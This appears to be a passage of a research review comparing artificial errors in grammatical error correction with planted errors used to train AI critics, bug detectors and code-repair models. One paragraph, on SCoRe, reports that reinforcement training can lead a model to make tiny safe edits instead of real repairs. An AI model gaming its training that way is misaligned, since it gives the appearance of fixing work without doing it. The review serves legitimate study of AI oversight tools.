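| Correcting program | Estonian | Ukrainian | German |
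|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four examples | 67.52 | 36.54 | 66.08 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, four examples | 67.67 | 40.10 | 65.12 |
| Best earlier system | 67.40 | 68.17 | 76.30 |
| Llama, real pairs only | 67.54 | 72.12 | 74.31 |
| Llama, spellchecker noise, then real pairs | 68.14 | 72.92 | 75.85 |
| Llama, learned errors, then real pairs | 69.97 | 74.09 | 76.75 |

Adding learned errors to the real pairs raised scores by 2.0 to 2.4 points, while adding spellchecker noise raised them by 0.6 to 1.5. The difference between the two is statistically significant for Estonian and German. The team could not check significance for Ukrainian because the test's organisers keep its answers private.

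Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) built the best earlier Ukrainian system, described in *Comparative Study of Models Trained on Synthetic Data for Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction*. They wrote procedures to imitate most of the error types classified in the Ukrainian learner corpus, and also tried translating sentences into Russian and back. Llama beat their system by about 4 points after training on the same human corrections and no artificial errors. Starting with a larger network seems to have helped more than tailoring errors to the language.

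GPT-4 did as well in Estonian as a program trained on 9,000 corrected sentences. It found slightly more of the errors than the best Llama program in Estonian (59.0% against 57.8%) and German (69.8% against 68.7%), but its precision was lower, by about 4 points in Estonian and 14 in German. It did badly in Ukrainian, where punctuation makes up 43% of the errors and the error rate is about half that of the German text. Luhtaru and colleagues point to other studies in which GPT models did poorly on punctuation and rewrote sentences more than necessary.

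Those models are three years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models correct errors. But the scoring problem is likely to persist, because a model loses precision when it makes stylistic improvements that the annotator did not make.

### How much real text the generator needs

Smaller models could generate useful errors too. Luhtaru and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, to make errors, and the resulting correction programs came within half a point of the Llama ones in Estonian and German. Errors from mT5, a general-purpose network of about the same size, were much worse training data at first. In German, the program trained on them scored 54.96 before it was given any real pairs, against 71.29 for the one trained on Llama's errors. After both were trained on real pairs, the scores were 74.77 and 76.75. Koyama and colleagues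 had found the same kind of convergence in English.

Prompting needs very little corrected text, but the prompt had to be adjusted. The team's first prompt gave GPT-3.5 two examples and asked for grammar and spelling mistakes, and some kinds of error never appeared. The final version uses four examples and a higher temperature, and asks for mistakes a language learner might make in spelling, grammar, word choice, word order, punctuation and style. Adding errors to 100,000 Ukrainian sentences cost $172 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and would have cost about $1,350 with GPT-4-Turbo.

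The next table compares correction programs trained on 100,000 sentences from each source. The precision, recall and first F0.5 columns show scores before training on real pairs.

| Language and source of errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 before real pairs | F0.5 after real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian, prompted GPT-3.5 | 71.72 | 44.20 | 63.78 | 67.63 |
| Estonian, fine-tuned Llama | 67.57 | 50.89 | 63.41 | 67.91 |
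| Ukrainian, prompted GPT-3.5 | 28.61 | 22.16 | 27.04 | 72.49 |
| Ukrainian, fine-tuned Llama | 40.00 | 19.87 | 33.26 | 72.12 |
| German, prompted GPT-3.5 | 70.55 | 49.61 | 65.05 | 75.58 |
| German, fine-tuned Llama | 70.07 | 59.11 | 67.56 | 76.25 |

In Estonian and German, training on prompted errors gave good precision, but recall was 7 to 10 points lower than with learned errors. The theory predicts this if the prompted model leaves out some kinds of error or makes too few errors. Further training on real pairs removed nearly all of the gap.

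They also removed most of the benefit. Compared with training on real pairs alone, adding 100,000 artificial sentences of either sort raised scores by at most 0.4 points in Estonian and Ukrainian, and by 1.3 to 1.9 in German. The larger gains in the earlier table came from adding a million.

Even with a strong language model, the real sample was needed. A program trained only on prompted errors scored lower than one trained on real pairs, by about 4 points in Estonian, 9 in German and 45 in Ukrainian. More artificial text didn't help in Ukrainian, where training on a million of Llama's sentences gave a score of 28.39, lower than training on 100,000. Llama had learned from 31,000 real Ukrainian pairs, so it wasn't short of examples. Luhtaru and colleagues suspect a mismatch in the subject matter of the clean text or in how often each error occurs.

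They also trained programs on artificial sets of the same size as the real ones. In Estonian and German, all the artificial sets gave about the same precision as real pairs, but recall differed. Training on errors from language models gave recall closer to that of real pairs than training on a million sentences of spellchecker noise did. Although GPT-4-Turbo is the stronger model, its errors were slightly worse training data than GPT-3.5's in these two languages and about equal in Ukrainian.

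### How the errors differ from learners' errors

The team annotated 100 Estonian sentences from each generator, using the scheme that others had applied to the learner test set. It also tried to annotate spellchecker noise but gave up because so few of the changes fitted any category. Many of the language models' edits were not proper errors either. The table gives these problematic edits as percentages of all edits.

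| Problem | Fine-tuned Llama | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, or lost words that the meaning depends on | 22.7 | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| Optional change, with both versions acceptable | 10.8 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Swap for a synonym | 6.2 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Word damaged beyond recognition | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Correction of a mistake already in the text | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 45.7 | 34.3 | 25.6 |

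Each of these makes a bad training pair. A synonym swap teaches the correction program to change good Estonian, and no program could restore a sentence that has lost half its meaning.

By this count Llama was the worst generator, with nearly half its edits unusable, yet programs trained on its errors did about as well as those trained on GPT-3.5's in Estonian and better in German. The annotators thought Llama's mix of error types was closer to the learners', presumably because it had trained on thousands of learner sentences instead of seeing only four. Covering the learners' types of error may therefore have mattered more than making each edit plausible. The annotators' comparison can't settle this, because it covered only 100 sentences per generator, in one language.

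All the generators made too few word-order errors and left out too few punctuation marks. The programs trained on their output were weak at correcting those errors. They were also weak at correcting badly chosen words, where most of the problematic edits occurred. The artificial data had more errors in spelling and in noun and verb forms than the learners' text, and the programs corrected these about as well as a program trained on real pairs, or better. Raising recall for one kind of error therefore seems to require a generator that makes enough of that error, and naming the error in the prompt did not guarantee that.

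### Whether artificial errors still add accuracy

In the three languages above, errors written by large language models give a gain of about 2 points for a program that starts from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Stahlberg and Kumar's largest network gained at most about 1 point in any of their four languages. Gains are harder to get in English because it has far more learner text.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Grammatical Error Correction via Contextual Data Augmentation*, tried to add artificial errors in English at the fine-tuning stage, where mixing them with real data has often lowered scores. They attributed the lower scores to error frequencies that don't match the real data and to wrong labels, such as a pair that marks "I think you are right" as a mistake for "I think that you are right".

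For the first problem, they reversed the usual order of work. Other methods start from a correct sentence and look for an error to put in it. Wang and colleagues start from an error and have a language model write a sentence around it:

1. ERRANT extracts learners' edits from the real corpora, with or without neighbouring words. One learner wrote "move one place to another", which gives the edit "move one" for "move from one".
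2. A program samples edits at the frequency with which learners made them.
3. The language model receives only the correct side, "move from one", and writes a sentence containing it, such as "They move from one place to another."
4. The program replaces the correct words with the learner's version in half the sentences and leaves the rest correct, to keep the share of faulty sentences close to the real data.

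Because the language model does not have to produce the errors itself, they stay exactly as learners made them. Their placement is realistic only if the edit includes some context. When the edit is just a missing "from", the method produces "They are coming the city center", which learners may or may not write.

To address the second problem, they relabelled the pairs. A program already trained on the real data corrected each artificial sentence, and its correction replaced the original sentence as the answer.

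The baseline network had 400 million parameters. It was pre-trained on about 180 million sentences generated by Stahlberg and Kumar's tagged corruption, then fine-tuned in two rounds, first on the four learner corpora and then on BEA-2019 alone. Wang and colleagues added 2 million new sentences to the first round and 200,000 to the second.

| Training data | CoNLL-2014 precision | CoNLL-2014 recall | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 | BEA-2019 precision | BEA-2019 recall | BEA-2019 F0.5 |
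|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.8 | 53.5 | 68.6 | 74.5 | 68.9 | 73.5 |
| Plus new sentences, original labels | 76.7 | 44.8 | 67.1 | 76.1 | 67.3 | 74.1 |
| Plus new sentences, relabelled | 76.2 | 52.2 | 69.8 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 75.4 |

Training on the relabelled data raised the network's scores by 1.2 points on one test and 1.9 on the other, bringing it roughly level with an 11-billion-parameter network that had scored 68.9 and 75.9. With the original labels, recall on CoNLL-2014 dropped by almost 9 points. This may be because the language model made mistakes of its own that the original labels treat as correct English, so the network learns to leave such mistakes alone. Relabelling would correct many of them.

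The gain came entirely from precision, and recall fell slightly on both tests. This makes sense because relabelled answers can only contain corrections that the baseline program already makes. Training on them can help it make fewer wrong corrections, but can hardly teach it to correct new kinds of error. If precision and recall count equally, the gain on CoNLL-2014 disappears (62.0 before and after) and the one on BEA-2019 shrinks to about 0.6 points. A stricter threshold might have achieved part of the same improvement without any new data.

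The benefit of artificial errors also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Cotet, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) give separate scores for different kinds of text in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian*, which first appeared in 2020. Their corpus has about 10,000 pairs of incorrect and corrected text. Most are sentences and phrases from Romanian television and radio that the broadcasting regulator had corrected, and the rest are common written mistakes. They pre-trained a network on 10 million Wikipedia sentences with spellchecker noise, then fine-tuned it on the real pairs. The table compares its F0.5 with that of a much smaller network trained only on real pairs.

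| Kind of text | Real pairs only | Artificial errors, then real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written mistakes | 47.1 | 62.7 |
| Broadcast phrases without a verb | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Broadcast sentences | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| All | 44.4 | 53.8 |

Some of the gain must come from the larger network, but the network was the same size for all three kinds of text, so size alone doesn't explain why the gain ranged from 1.4 to 15.6 points. Spellchecker noise resembles written slips, but it doesn't imitate the unidiomatic or overly informal words that the broadcast corrections often replace. Cotet and colleagues add that the written mistakes and the artificial data both came from Wikipedia, so the style of the text may explain part of the difference.

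The pre-training also caused some wrong corrections, because the noise had trained the program to swap similarly spelled words. In a report that a man had vomited in a taxi, the program changed *vomat* ("vomited") to *votat* ("voted"). It also changed *trickuri*, an English borrowing meaning "tricks", to *tricouri* ("T-shirts"), where the annotator wanted "secrets".

### A method for each kind of error

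Timpuriu, Cercel and Cercel (2026), in *RoLegalGEC*, wanted a corrector for Romanian legal text but had no corrected legal writing to train it on. They defined 20 types of error and put them into 350,000 passages of legislation and European Parliament debates. Random noise produced the misspellings, spacing errors and word-order errors (57% of the total). Lists of possible confusions supplied wrong prepositions, conjunctions, determiners, pronouns and punctuation marks (21%). For the remaining 12 types (23%), which require some grammatical analysis of the sentence, they prompted GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which they used sparingly because of the cost.

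Much of this noise is less realistic than the division of labour suggests. A preposition has a 30% chance of being replaced with another chosen at random from a list of 35, so "next to" is as likely to become "without" or "via" as "around". The noise leaves a word unchanged 70% of the time, whereas 81.5% of the words in Cotet and colleagues' corpus are unchanged. Timpuriu and colleagues chose the lower figure to give the programs more errors to learn from.

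In their trials with prompts, RoMistral-7b, a Romanian language model, often could not find the part of speech it had to change. GPT-4o put the English word "most" into a Romanian sentence when the prompt was in Romanian, and did better with prompts in English. When asked for an adjective in the wrong degree, it changed the title of Romania's official gazette to "the most Official Gazette". The team accepted this as a correct corruption, and it does fit the requested type, but a lawyer seems unlikely to make this error.

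For most error types, the team added two examples to the prompt, taken from books on common mistakes in Romanian and from the best outputs of earlier trials. Without these examples, GPT-4o changed an adjective beside the subject when asked to make a verb disagree with its subject. It also altered the verb *comunicat* ("communicated"), mistaking it for the noun spelled the same way ("statement"). The examples corrected the first mistake. In the second case, they led the model to change a real noun, but the output printed in the paper still contains the altered verb, unlabelled. The trial covered only 12 sentences, one for each error type.

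The best detection program reached an F0.5 of 80.8. The best correction program reached 55.6, or 55.8 when it also received labels showing where the errors were. Detection was weakest on prepositions, where no program scored above 50.2. The same methods produced the errors in the 35,000 test passages, so these scores measure how well a program undoes this particular mixture of errors and are not evidence about the errors that Romanian lawyers make. Timpuriu and colleagues compare their correction scores favourably with the earlier Romanian results of Cotet and colleagues, who tested on natural errors, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

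Other researchers still prefer rules when they need exact control. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, put learner-like errors into prompts and found that the models' answers became more biased. They note that existing methods differ in which errors they imitate best and in how much control they give over error rate and type. They chose rules based on parts of speech, much like Kakao's, with frequencies taken from learner corpora. These rules produce only determiner, preposition, verb and spelling errors, which account for 37% to 43% of the edits in the main English corpora, but they let the researchers choose which part of the prompt to put errors in and bring the average error rate to within one percentage point of a target.

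## Experiments on AI models trained on planted errors

Training an AI critic is much like training a GEC program, except that the critic checks a model's work instead of a learner's. The table compares the two.

| Grammar correction | AI critic |
|---|---|
| The learner | The model whose work the critic checks |
| A learner corpus | A sample of that model's own flawed answers, with the flaws marked |
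| Correct English from newspapers or Wikipedia | Answers known to be right |
| An artificial error | A planted error |
| A confusion matrix or trained generator | The rules, people or models that plant the errors |
| A needless change to a correct sentence | A complaint about correct work |
| Fine-tuning on learner text | Final training on natural flaws |
| A test on learners' essays | A test on natural flaws |

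Planted errors can also be unrealistic in the same four ways as artificial grammatical errors. They may leave out kinds of mistake that the model makes, or include the right kinds in the wrong proportions. They may be far more frequent than natural errors, or occur in steps that the model would have got right.

GEC programs trained only on artificial errors usually did badly on learners' writing, and the big gains came from later fine-tuning on real text. The last two rows of the table therefore matter most in judging an experiment on critics. Some experiments don't train the critic on natural flaws, and others don't test it on them.

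### Planted mistakes in arithmetic and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues took their idea from self-driving cars. A driving program trained only on good driving tends to drift out of its lane because it hasn't learned how to get back. Another team had fixed this by artificially shifting the camera during training and teaching the program to steer back. Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent on three language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

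The models had two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid. In the Sudoku solutions, every move filled a cell for which only one number was still possible. The researchers trained one copy of each model on correct step-by-step solutions. For the other copy, they planted one to four mistakes in 20% of the solutions, at random places. Each planted mistake had three parts:

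1. a wrong step in place of the correct one, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the correct step, 9872 + 86380 = 96252

The researchers trained the model to write the second and third parts. They left the first part out of the training signal so that the model would not learn to make the mistake.

To choose the arithmetic mistakes, they read the errors of the Qwen model and of a second Gemma model held out of the main experiment. In addition steps, half of the planted mistakes were carrying errors, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a small random number. They adjusted the share of each type to maximize the held-out model's accuracy. In Sudoku, half of the planted moves were invalid, mostly because they broke the rules, and half filled a cell that could still have taken another number. Models trained with only invalid moves did not learn to correct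 themselves, which looks like the coverage problem in GEC.

The researchers then checked how often the planted arithmetic mistakes included the models' own. They collected 100 faulty solutions from the copies trained on correct work, cut each one off just before its first wrong step, and had their program plant 10,000 mistakes at that point. The model's exact mistake was among them 95.3% of the time for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. In about 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's, the program had a more than 15% chance of producing that exact mistake. They report no such check for Sudoku.

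In the main test, each trained model continued a solution that broke off right after its first mistake. The test measured whether the model's next step announced a mistake and whether the step after that was correct. Some mistakes were planted, and others were made naturally by the copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows the share of mistakes the models recognised in three of the cases.

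| Model and task | Planted mistakes (%) | Natural mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

Recognition dropped steeply for every combination of model and task except Qwen on multiplication, where the share of mistakes the model corrected still fell from 99% to 40%. Out of every 100 natural mistakes, Qwen recognized 78 and corrected 40, leaving 38 that it recognized but did not correct.

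When Qwen failed to correct a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong answer again, in 25% of cases according to the paper. But the paper's discussion section reports that a model that announces a mistake without fixing it almost always repeats the original step. That would put the figure well over half, so the true frequency is unclear.

Training on planted mistakes raised final accuracy on Sudoku by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama, but not for Gemma. On multiplication, the gains were below 5%. Giving more weight to the recognition and correction steps in training made no real difference. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words produced only a modest gain, for the two weaker models on multiplication.

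### Why the models missed their own mistakes

Wu and colleagues blame the context in which the planted mistakes appeared. Their program could plant a mistake at any step, whereas a model makes its own mistakes at the steps where it has difficulty with that particular problem. The planted mistakes therefore looked like natural ones but occurred under different conditions. In GEC terms this is a failure of placement, in theory the hardest mismatch to repair. They conclude that training has to match a model's own errors closely, and that this is why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has worked better. They ran no reinforcement learning on these tasks, so that comparison relies on other people's results.

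One of those results comes from SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its own first answers. According to the summary in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), SCoRe's developers found that such training can fail because the correction examples don't match the mistakes the model currently makes, or because the model learns to make tiny, safe edits instead of real repairs.

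One of Wu and colleagues' own findings doesn't fit well with the explanation from context. They tried more complex ways of choosing where to plant mistakes, and these did not help. But the paper doesn't describe these methods, and they would test the explanation fairly only if they put mistakes where the model actually makes them.

A rival explanation is that a model can't detect an error it would make again. Suppose a model checks a step by redoing the calculation and comparing the two results, and that it gets 8% of steps wrong, always in the same way. Its result will nearly always differ from a planted one, so it will flag close to 100% of planted mistakes. But when it redoes a step it got wrong itself, it will get the same wrong number, so it will flag none of its own mistakes. This gap in detection would be just as large if the planted mistakes matched the natural ones perfectly in kind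 and proportion.

The repeated wrong answers fit this account well, since the model still seems to treat its original step as the most likely one. The Sudoku results fit it less well. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, so a model should be able to catch a bad move without redoing the work. But recognition fell steeply there too. However, nobody measured whether the planted Sudoku mistakes covered the natural ones, so an ordinary mismatch between the two could explain the fall. Some moves are also harder to check than it seems, because a legal move can still be wrong if another number was possible.

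Having each of the three models check the others' mistakes could help separate the two explanations. This would take fairly little extra work, but the researchers did not report such a test. If Qwen caught Gemma's natural errors much more often than its own, the rival explanation would become much more plausible. If it missed both equally often, the mismatch between planted and natural errors would be the better explanation.

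*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often correct an error in somebody else's text but leave the same error alone in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which tries to explain this blind spot, puts its average rate at 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the rate by 89.3%, so the models evidently already had the information they needed to correct the errors. For errors that the models had made themselves, the benchmark counted only those they had left uncorrected, and this selection accounts for part of the gap between how they handle their own errors and other people's.

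This blind spot can't explain the gap that Wu and colleagues found, because they put both planted and natural mistakes inside the model's own reasoning, and the models still caught most of the planted ones. But a critic reads the answer as somebody else's work, which makes mistakes easier to catch, so critics may do better than results on self-correction suggest.

The models in these experiments were also tiny by current standards, and the toy tasks had a single right answer at each step. Perhaps more important, the models were trained on planted mistakes but never on a sample of natural errors, so they are comparable to a GEC program that has only been pre-trained. The Edinburgh team's program also missed most errors at that stage, but it later became part of a winning system.

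### Critics and bug detectors for code

CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, is the best-known critic trained mostly on planted errors, and it also worked on natural ones. Contractors who planted bugs had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. On natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the finished critic's comments to a human reviewer's in 63% of comparisons. These bugs were somewhat easy to find, since a person had already caught all of them. McAleese and colleagues therefore also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic raised a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who didn't see the critic's comments marked "flawless" answers that low 6% of the time.

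Critics trained only on unmodified code, without planted bugs, did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 did the scoring in that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the reason was label quality, because raters agreed more about which critique was better when they knew what the bug was. Planting may therefore have helped by supplying a known answer, whether or not the bugs were realistic. The mismatch between planted and natural bugs still caused problems. The basic version of the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. The team made up for this with a search procedure that generated longer critiques and kept the best-scoring ones.

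He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, came closest to the GEC method of training on artificial errors and then on real ones. Their detector looked for a few simple bugs in Python functions, such as using the wrong variable or the wrong operator (say, "<" for "<="). For each of these two types they had about 150,000 planted bugs but only 626 and 872 real ones, extracted from the history of open-source projects. Real bugs are also very rare, and the test set had about 180 clean functions for every one with a misused variable. The table shows precision and recall on real bugs.

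| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, half the functions faulty | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Real bugs at their natural rate | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Both, mixed together | 5.7 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 41.6 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at the natural rate | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
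| Planted bugs, then real bugs at the natural rate | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

At least nine in ten warnings were false when the detectors were trained only on planted bugs. The detector for wrong variables never flagged anything when it was trained only on real ones. Mixing the two did little good, much as Kiyono and colleagues found when artificial sentences far outnumbered real ones. The bottom two rows differ only in whether the second round of training used planted or real bugs. Real bugs improved both precision and recall, whereas moving a threshold normally improves one at the expense of the other. This suggests that the wrong error rate was only part of the problem with the planted bugs.

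The error rate in the training data also mattered, and the odds argument doesn't fully predict its effect. As He and colleagues added more clean functions to the second round of training, the average precision across all thresholds rose from 7.4 to 21.0 for wrong variables and from 19.8 to 39.9 for wrong operators. If the rate affected only the threshold, that average would not have changed. The clean functions were also extra training data, which may explain the entire increase. When He and colleagues ran the detector on new open-source projects, they inspected 100 of its warnings about variables and judged 50 to be real bugs, 10 poor style and 40 false alarms.

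### Planted errors as test questions

Researchers also use planted errors to test critics, and such tests tend to be too easy. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) measured this for AI reviewers of hardware designs written as code. Twelve models reviewed two faulty versions of each design, one with a natural bug that a language model made while writing the code and one with a planted change such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than planted ones. A plausible reason given in the paper is that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a natural one is part of plausible-looking code that the model generated.

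These reviewers had no special training on planted bugs, so the result is about testing with planted bugs, not training on them. The gap was also small compared with the reviewers' false alarms. They rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs, and planted bugs can't reveal that, because the correct designs are the same either way. The benchmark also shows that natural errors can mislead. At first, most of the models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator, but this changed when the researchers audited the simulations that decide whether a design is faulty. Careless corrections in a learner corpus cause similar problems.

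Planted errors were also easier in a newspaper experiment. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections published by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. Some articles had named the wrong state or written "per barrel" for "per gallon". Others had the wrong Chinese character in a name, pronounced the same as the right one. The researchers sorted the errors into 11 categories and wrote programs to plant seven of them in other Nikkei articles. One planted error changed the host of the 1994 World Cup from the United States to Brazil.

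They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 six examples and asked it to mark the wrong words. Its F1 was 52.0 on the planted errors and 16.9 on 147 real corrections. When it had to pick out whole sentences instead, its scores were 43.8 and 10.6.

The researchers trained two smaller models on about 69,000 planted and untouched articles. The better one rose from 10.9 to 36.2 on planted errors, but they did not try either model on the real corrections, so the study does not show whether training on planted errors helps a model find real ones. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the real errors demand more background knowledge and are more complicated than a swapped word. There is probably also a selection effect. A real error only reaches the corrections column after reporters and editors have overlooked it, so the obvious ones have already been removed. Critics of AI output face a similar problem when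 a model has already checked its own answer.

A better generator can narrow the gap between planted and natural errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, generated errors in tables of data. An older rule-based tool would turn the film title "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX". They instead trained a language model on real errors from 12 datasets, as a GEC team would train a back-translation model on a learner corpus. Their model replaced the title with "The Truman Show", and a running time of 142 minutes with 521. For nearly all the datasets, error detectors scored about the same on the model's errors as on real ones. The errors are therefore good for testing detectors, but this is weaker evidence that they are good for training them, since GEC data that fooled human judges did not always train the best program.

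### Successes with planted errors since 2025

The most encouraging recent results come from models that repair code. A program can check a repair by running tests, so training needs no human judge, and only computing time limits the supply of planted bugs.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had one model play two roles. As generator, it edited a correct program to break it. As fixer, it tried to repair the program using the output of the failed tests. The fixer earned a reward for each repair that passed the tests, and the generator earned one for bugs that the fixer could repair in some but not all of four attempts. As the fixer improved, the generator had to find harder bugs.

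Without intervention, the generator drifted towards unrealistic bugs, because most edits that break a test do not resemble mistakes anybody makes, and the rewards did not favour realistic bugs. The fixer kept getting better at fixing the generator's bugs, but its results on bugs from people and other models improved early in training and then declined.

To keep the process from drifting, the researchers added a pool of 900 reference bugs from the same sources as the test, though from different tasks. They sometimes gave the fixer a reference bug in place of a generated one, and they rewarded the generator for edits that resembled those in the pool. Either measure alone raised the average repair rate only slightly, from 29.1% to 29.5% or 30.9%. Together they raised it to 36.1%. Even a pool of only 50 bugs helped, much as small learner samples were enough to set artificial error rates in GEC.

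The test used 127 programming tasks, each with bugs from four sources. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired with different reference pools. "GPT-OSS" is an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters.

| Reference pool | Bugs people put in correct code | Faulty model code edited by people | Qwen's own bugs | GPT-OSS's own bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
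| Human sources only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Model sources only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| All four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

(The paper's own table gives the averages of the second and third rows the other way round, which doesn't fit the scores beside them.)

The paper describes bugs from all four sources as realistic, but annotators planted the ones in the first column on request. The third and fourth columns contain the natural errors of AI models, which are much harder to repair and are where the full pool helped most. Scores more than doubled on Qwen's bugs and rose by 69% on GPT-OSS's, although this amounts to only 11 to 16 more tasks in each case. A pool with only model bugs did worse on model bugs than the mixed pool did, so exact matching does not explain the gains. Choi and colleagues attribute the mixed pool's advantage to its greater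 variety, and many GEC results suggest the same.

The experiment also bears on the rival explanation for self-correction. The fixer started as the Qwen model whose bugs are in the third column. Before training, it repaired 7.1% of its own bugs and 7.0% of GPT-OSS's, so it was no worse on its own errors than on a stronger model's. But it could see from the test results that something was wrong, so these rates measure its ability to fix mistakes, not to notice them.

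Researchers can also get a model to make natural errors on demand. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an AI agent (a model that can edit files and run commands by itself) to add a new feature to an existing program. When the feature accidentally broke something else, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the agent to plant bugs deliberately. The accidental bugs were more varied in type, closer to the mix found in real projects, while the deliberate ones clustered in a few types.

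A model trained to repair code scored 2% better on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, when it was trained on accidental bugs rather than deliberate ones, and with about half as many examples. This is some of the best evidence that natural errors are more useful per example, but the two kinds of bug differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4, the model behind the agent, could repair only 41.4% of the accidental bugs, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate ones, so the accidental bugs may have been better practice because they were harder. They also weren't fully realistic, since they involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the bugs in the test.

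In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent planted bugs and tried to fix them. When a fix failed, the researchers gave the agent the broken result as a new bug, so its training material included its own natural errors as well as planted ones. The paper reports that the agent also got better at resolving problems that people had described in plain language.

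Planted errors have also helped models ignore wrong answers earlier in a conversation, which can lead them astray. *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted such answers during training. With reinforcement learning, accuracy in conversations that contained the model's own earlier mistakes was 43% higher than after the same training without planted errors, and 60% higher when the mistakes were the user's. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, which needs less compute, gave gains of 34% and 35%. These models learned to solve problems despite a wrong answer in the conversation, which is easier than finding the flaw in it, as a critic must.

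Filtering planted errors helps, as it did in GEC. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of faulty Java programs, cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which training on planted bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones worked better than training on a larger unfiltered set. In another of their tests, pre-training on the whole planted set made the final model worse. Bannihatti Kumar had found the same advantage in GEC for artificial sentences that a classifier accepted as plausible.

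None of these programs writes critiques, so CriticGPT is still the closest case to a critic that learned from planted errors and then performed well on natural ones. Like CriticGPT and the successful bug detector, the repair models had some contact with realistic errors or with a reliable check on the answer, whereas the models of Wu and colleagues had only planted mistakes to learn from.

### How learners differ from models

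Language learners' errors are stable. Russian speakers, for example, leave out "the" because Russian has no articles, so a team can reuse a learner corpus indefinitely. AI models change every few months, and their errors change with them. Errors also differ between models. When Choi and colleagues sorted the bugs in their benchmark, Qwen's were more often mistakes about data types and library functions, while GPT-OSS's were more often missed special cases, so a critic tuned to one model's bugs could be poorly prepared for the other's.

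The problem is worse for a model that learns to correct itself, because training changes the errors that it is meant to catch. The target changed even for OpenAI's contractors, because during data collection the team twice replaced the critic that their planted bugs had to fool. Much of the data was adversarial to plain ChatGPT rather than to CriticGPT.

However, a new sample of a model's errors is much easier to get than a new learner corpus, because a model can attempt a million problems overnight. For code, good tests also identify the failures automatically. Reliable judgements of which answers are wrong and why are scarcer, and for essays, legal advice or research plans they still require people. Planted errors are therefore most useful in the areas where it is hardest to check whether they resemble natural ones.

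Grammar errors are also local: most involve a word or two, and a reader can usually judge them from the sentence alone. A flaw in a long piece of AI work may depend on an assumption made several pages earlier, or on the interaction of files that are each fine by themselves. McAleese and colleagues tested only short pieces of code, and they acknowledge that real bugs can be spread over many lines and be difficult to explain. An error like "in Monday" is much easier to plant convincingly than a bad design decision, so the more important a flaw is, the less likely a simple edit is to imitate it.

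Finally, a GEC program has been trained on a vast amount of correct English and has no tendency to make learners' mistakes such as "informations" itself. A critic, however, often starts from the same network as the model it checks, as CriticGPT and ChatGPT did, and may share that model's gaps in knowledge. McAleese and colleagues ran into this limit, or a similar one, with problems from programming competitions. They paired correct and incorrect solutions to problems that ChatGPT could rarely solve, and asked contractors to pick the correct one with the help of the critic's comments. The comments made no significant difference because the critic couldn't find the bugs. The researchers think it failed because they had used far more computing power to find the solutions than to criticise them.
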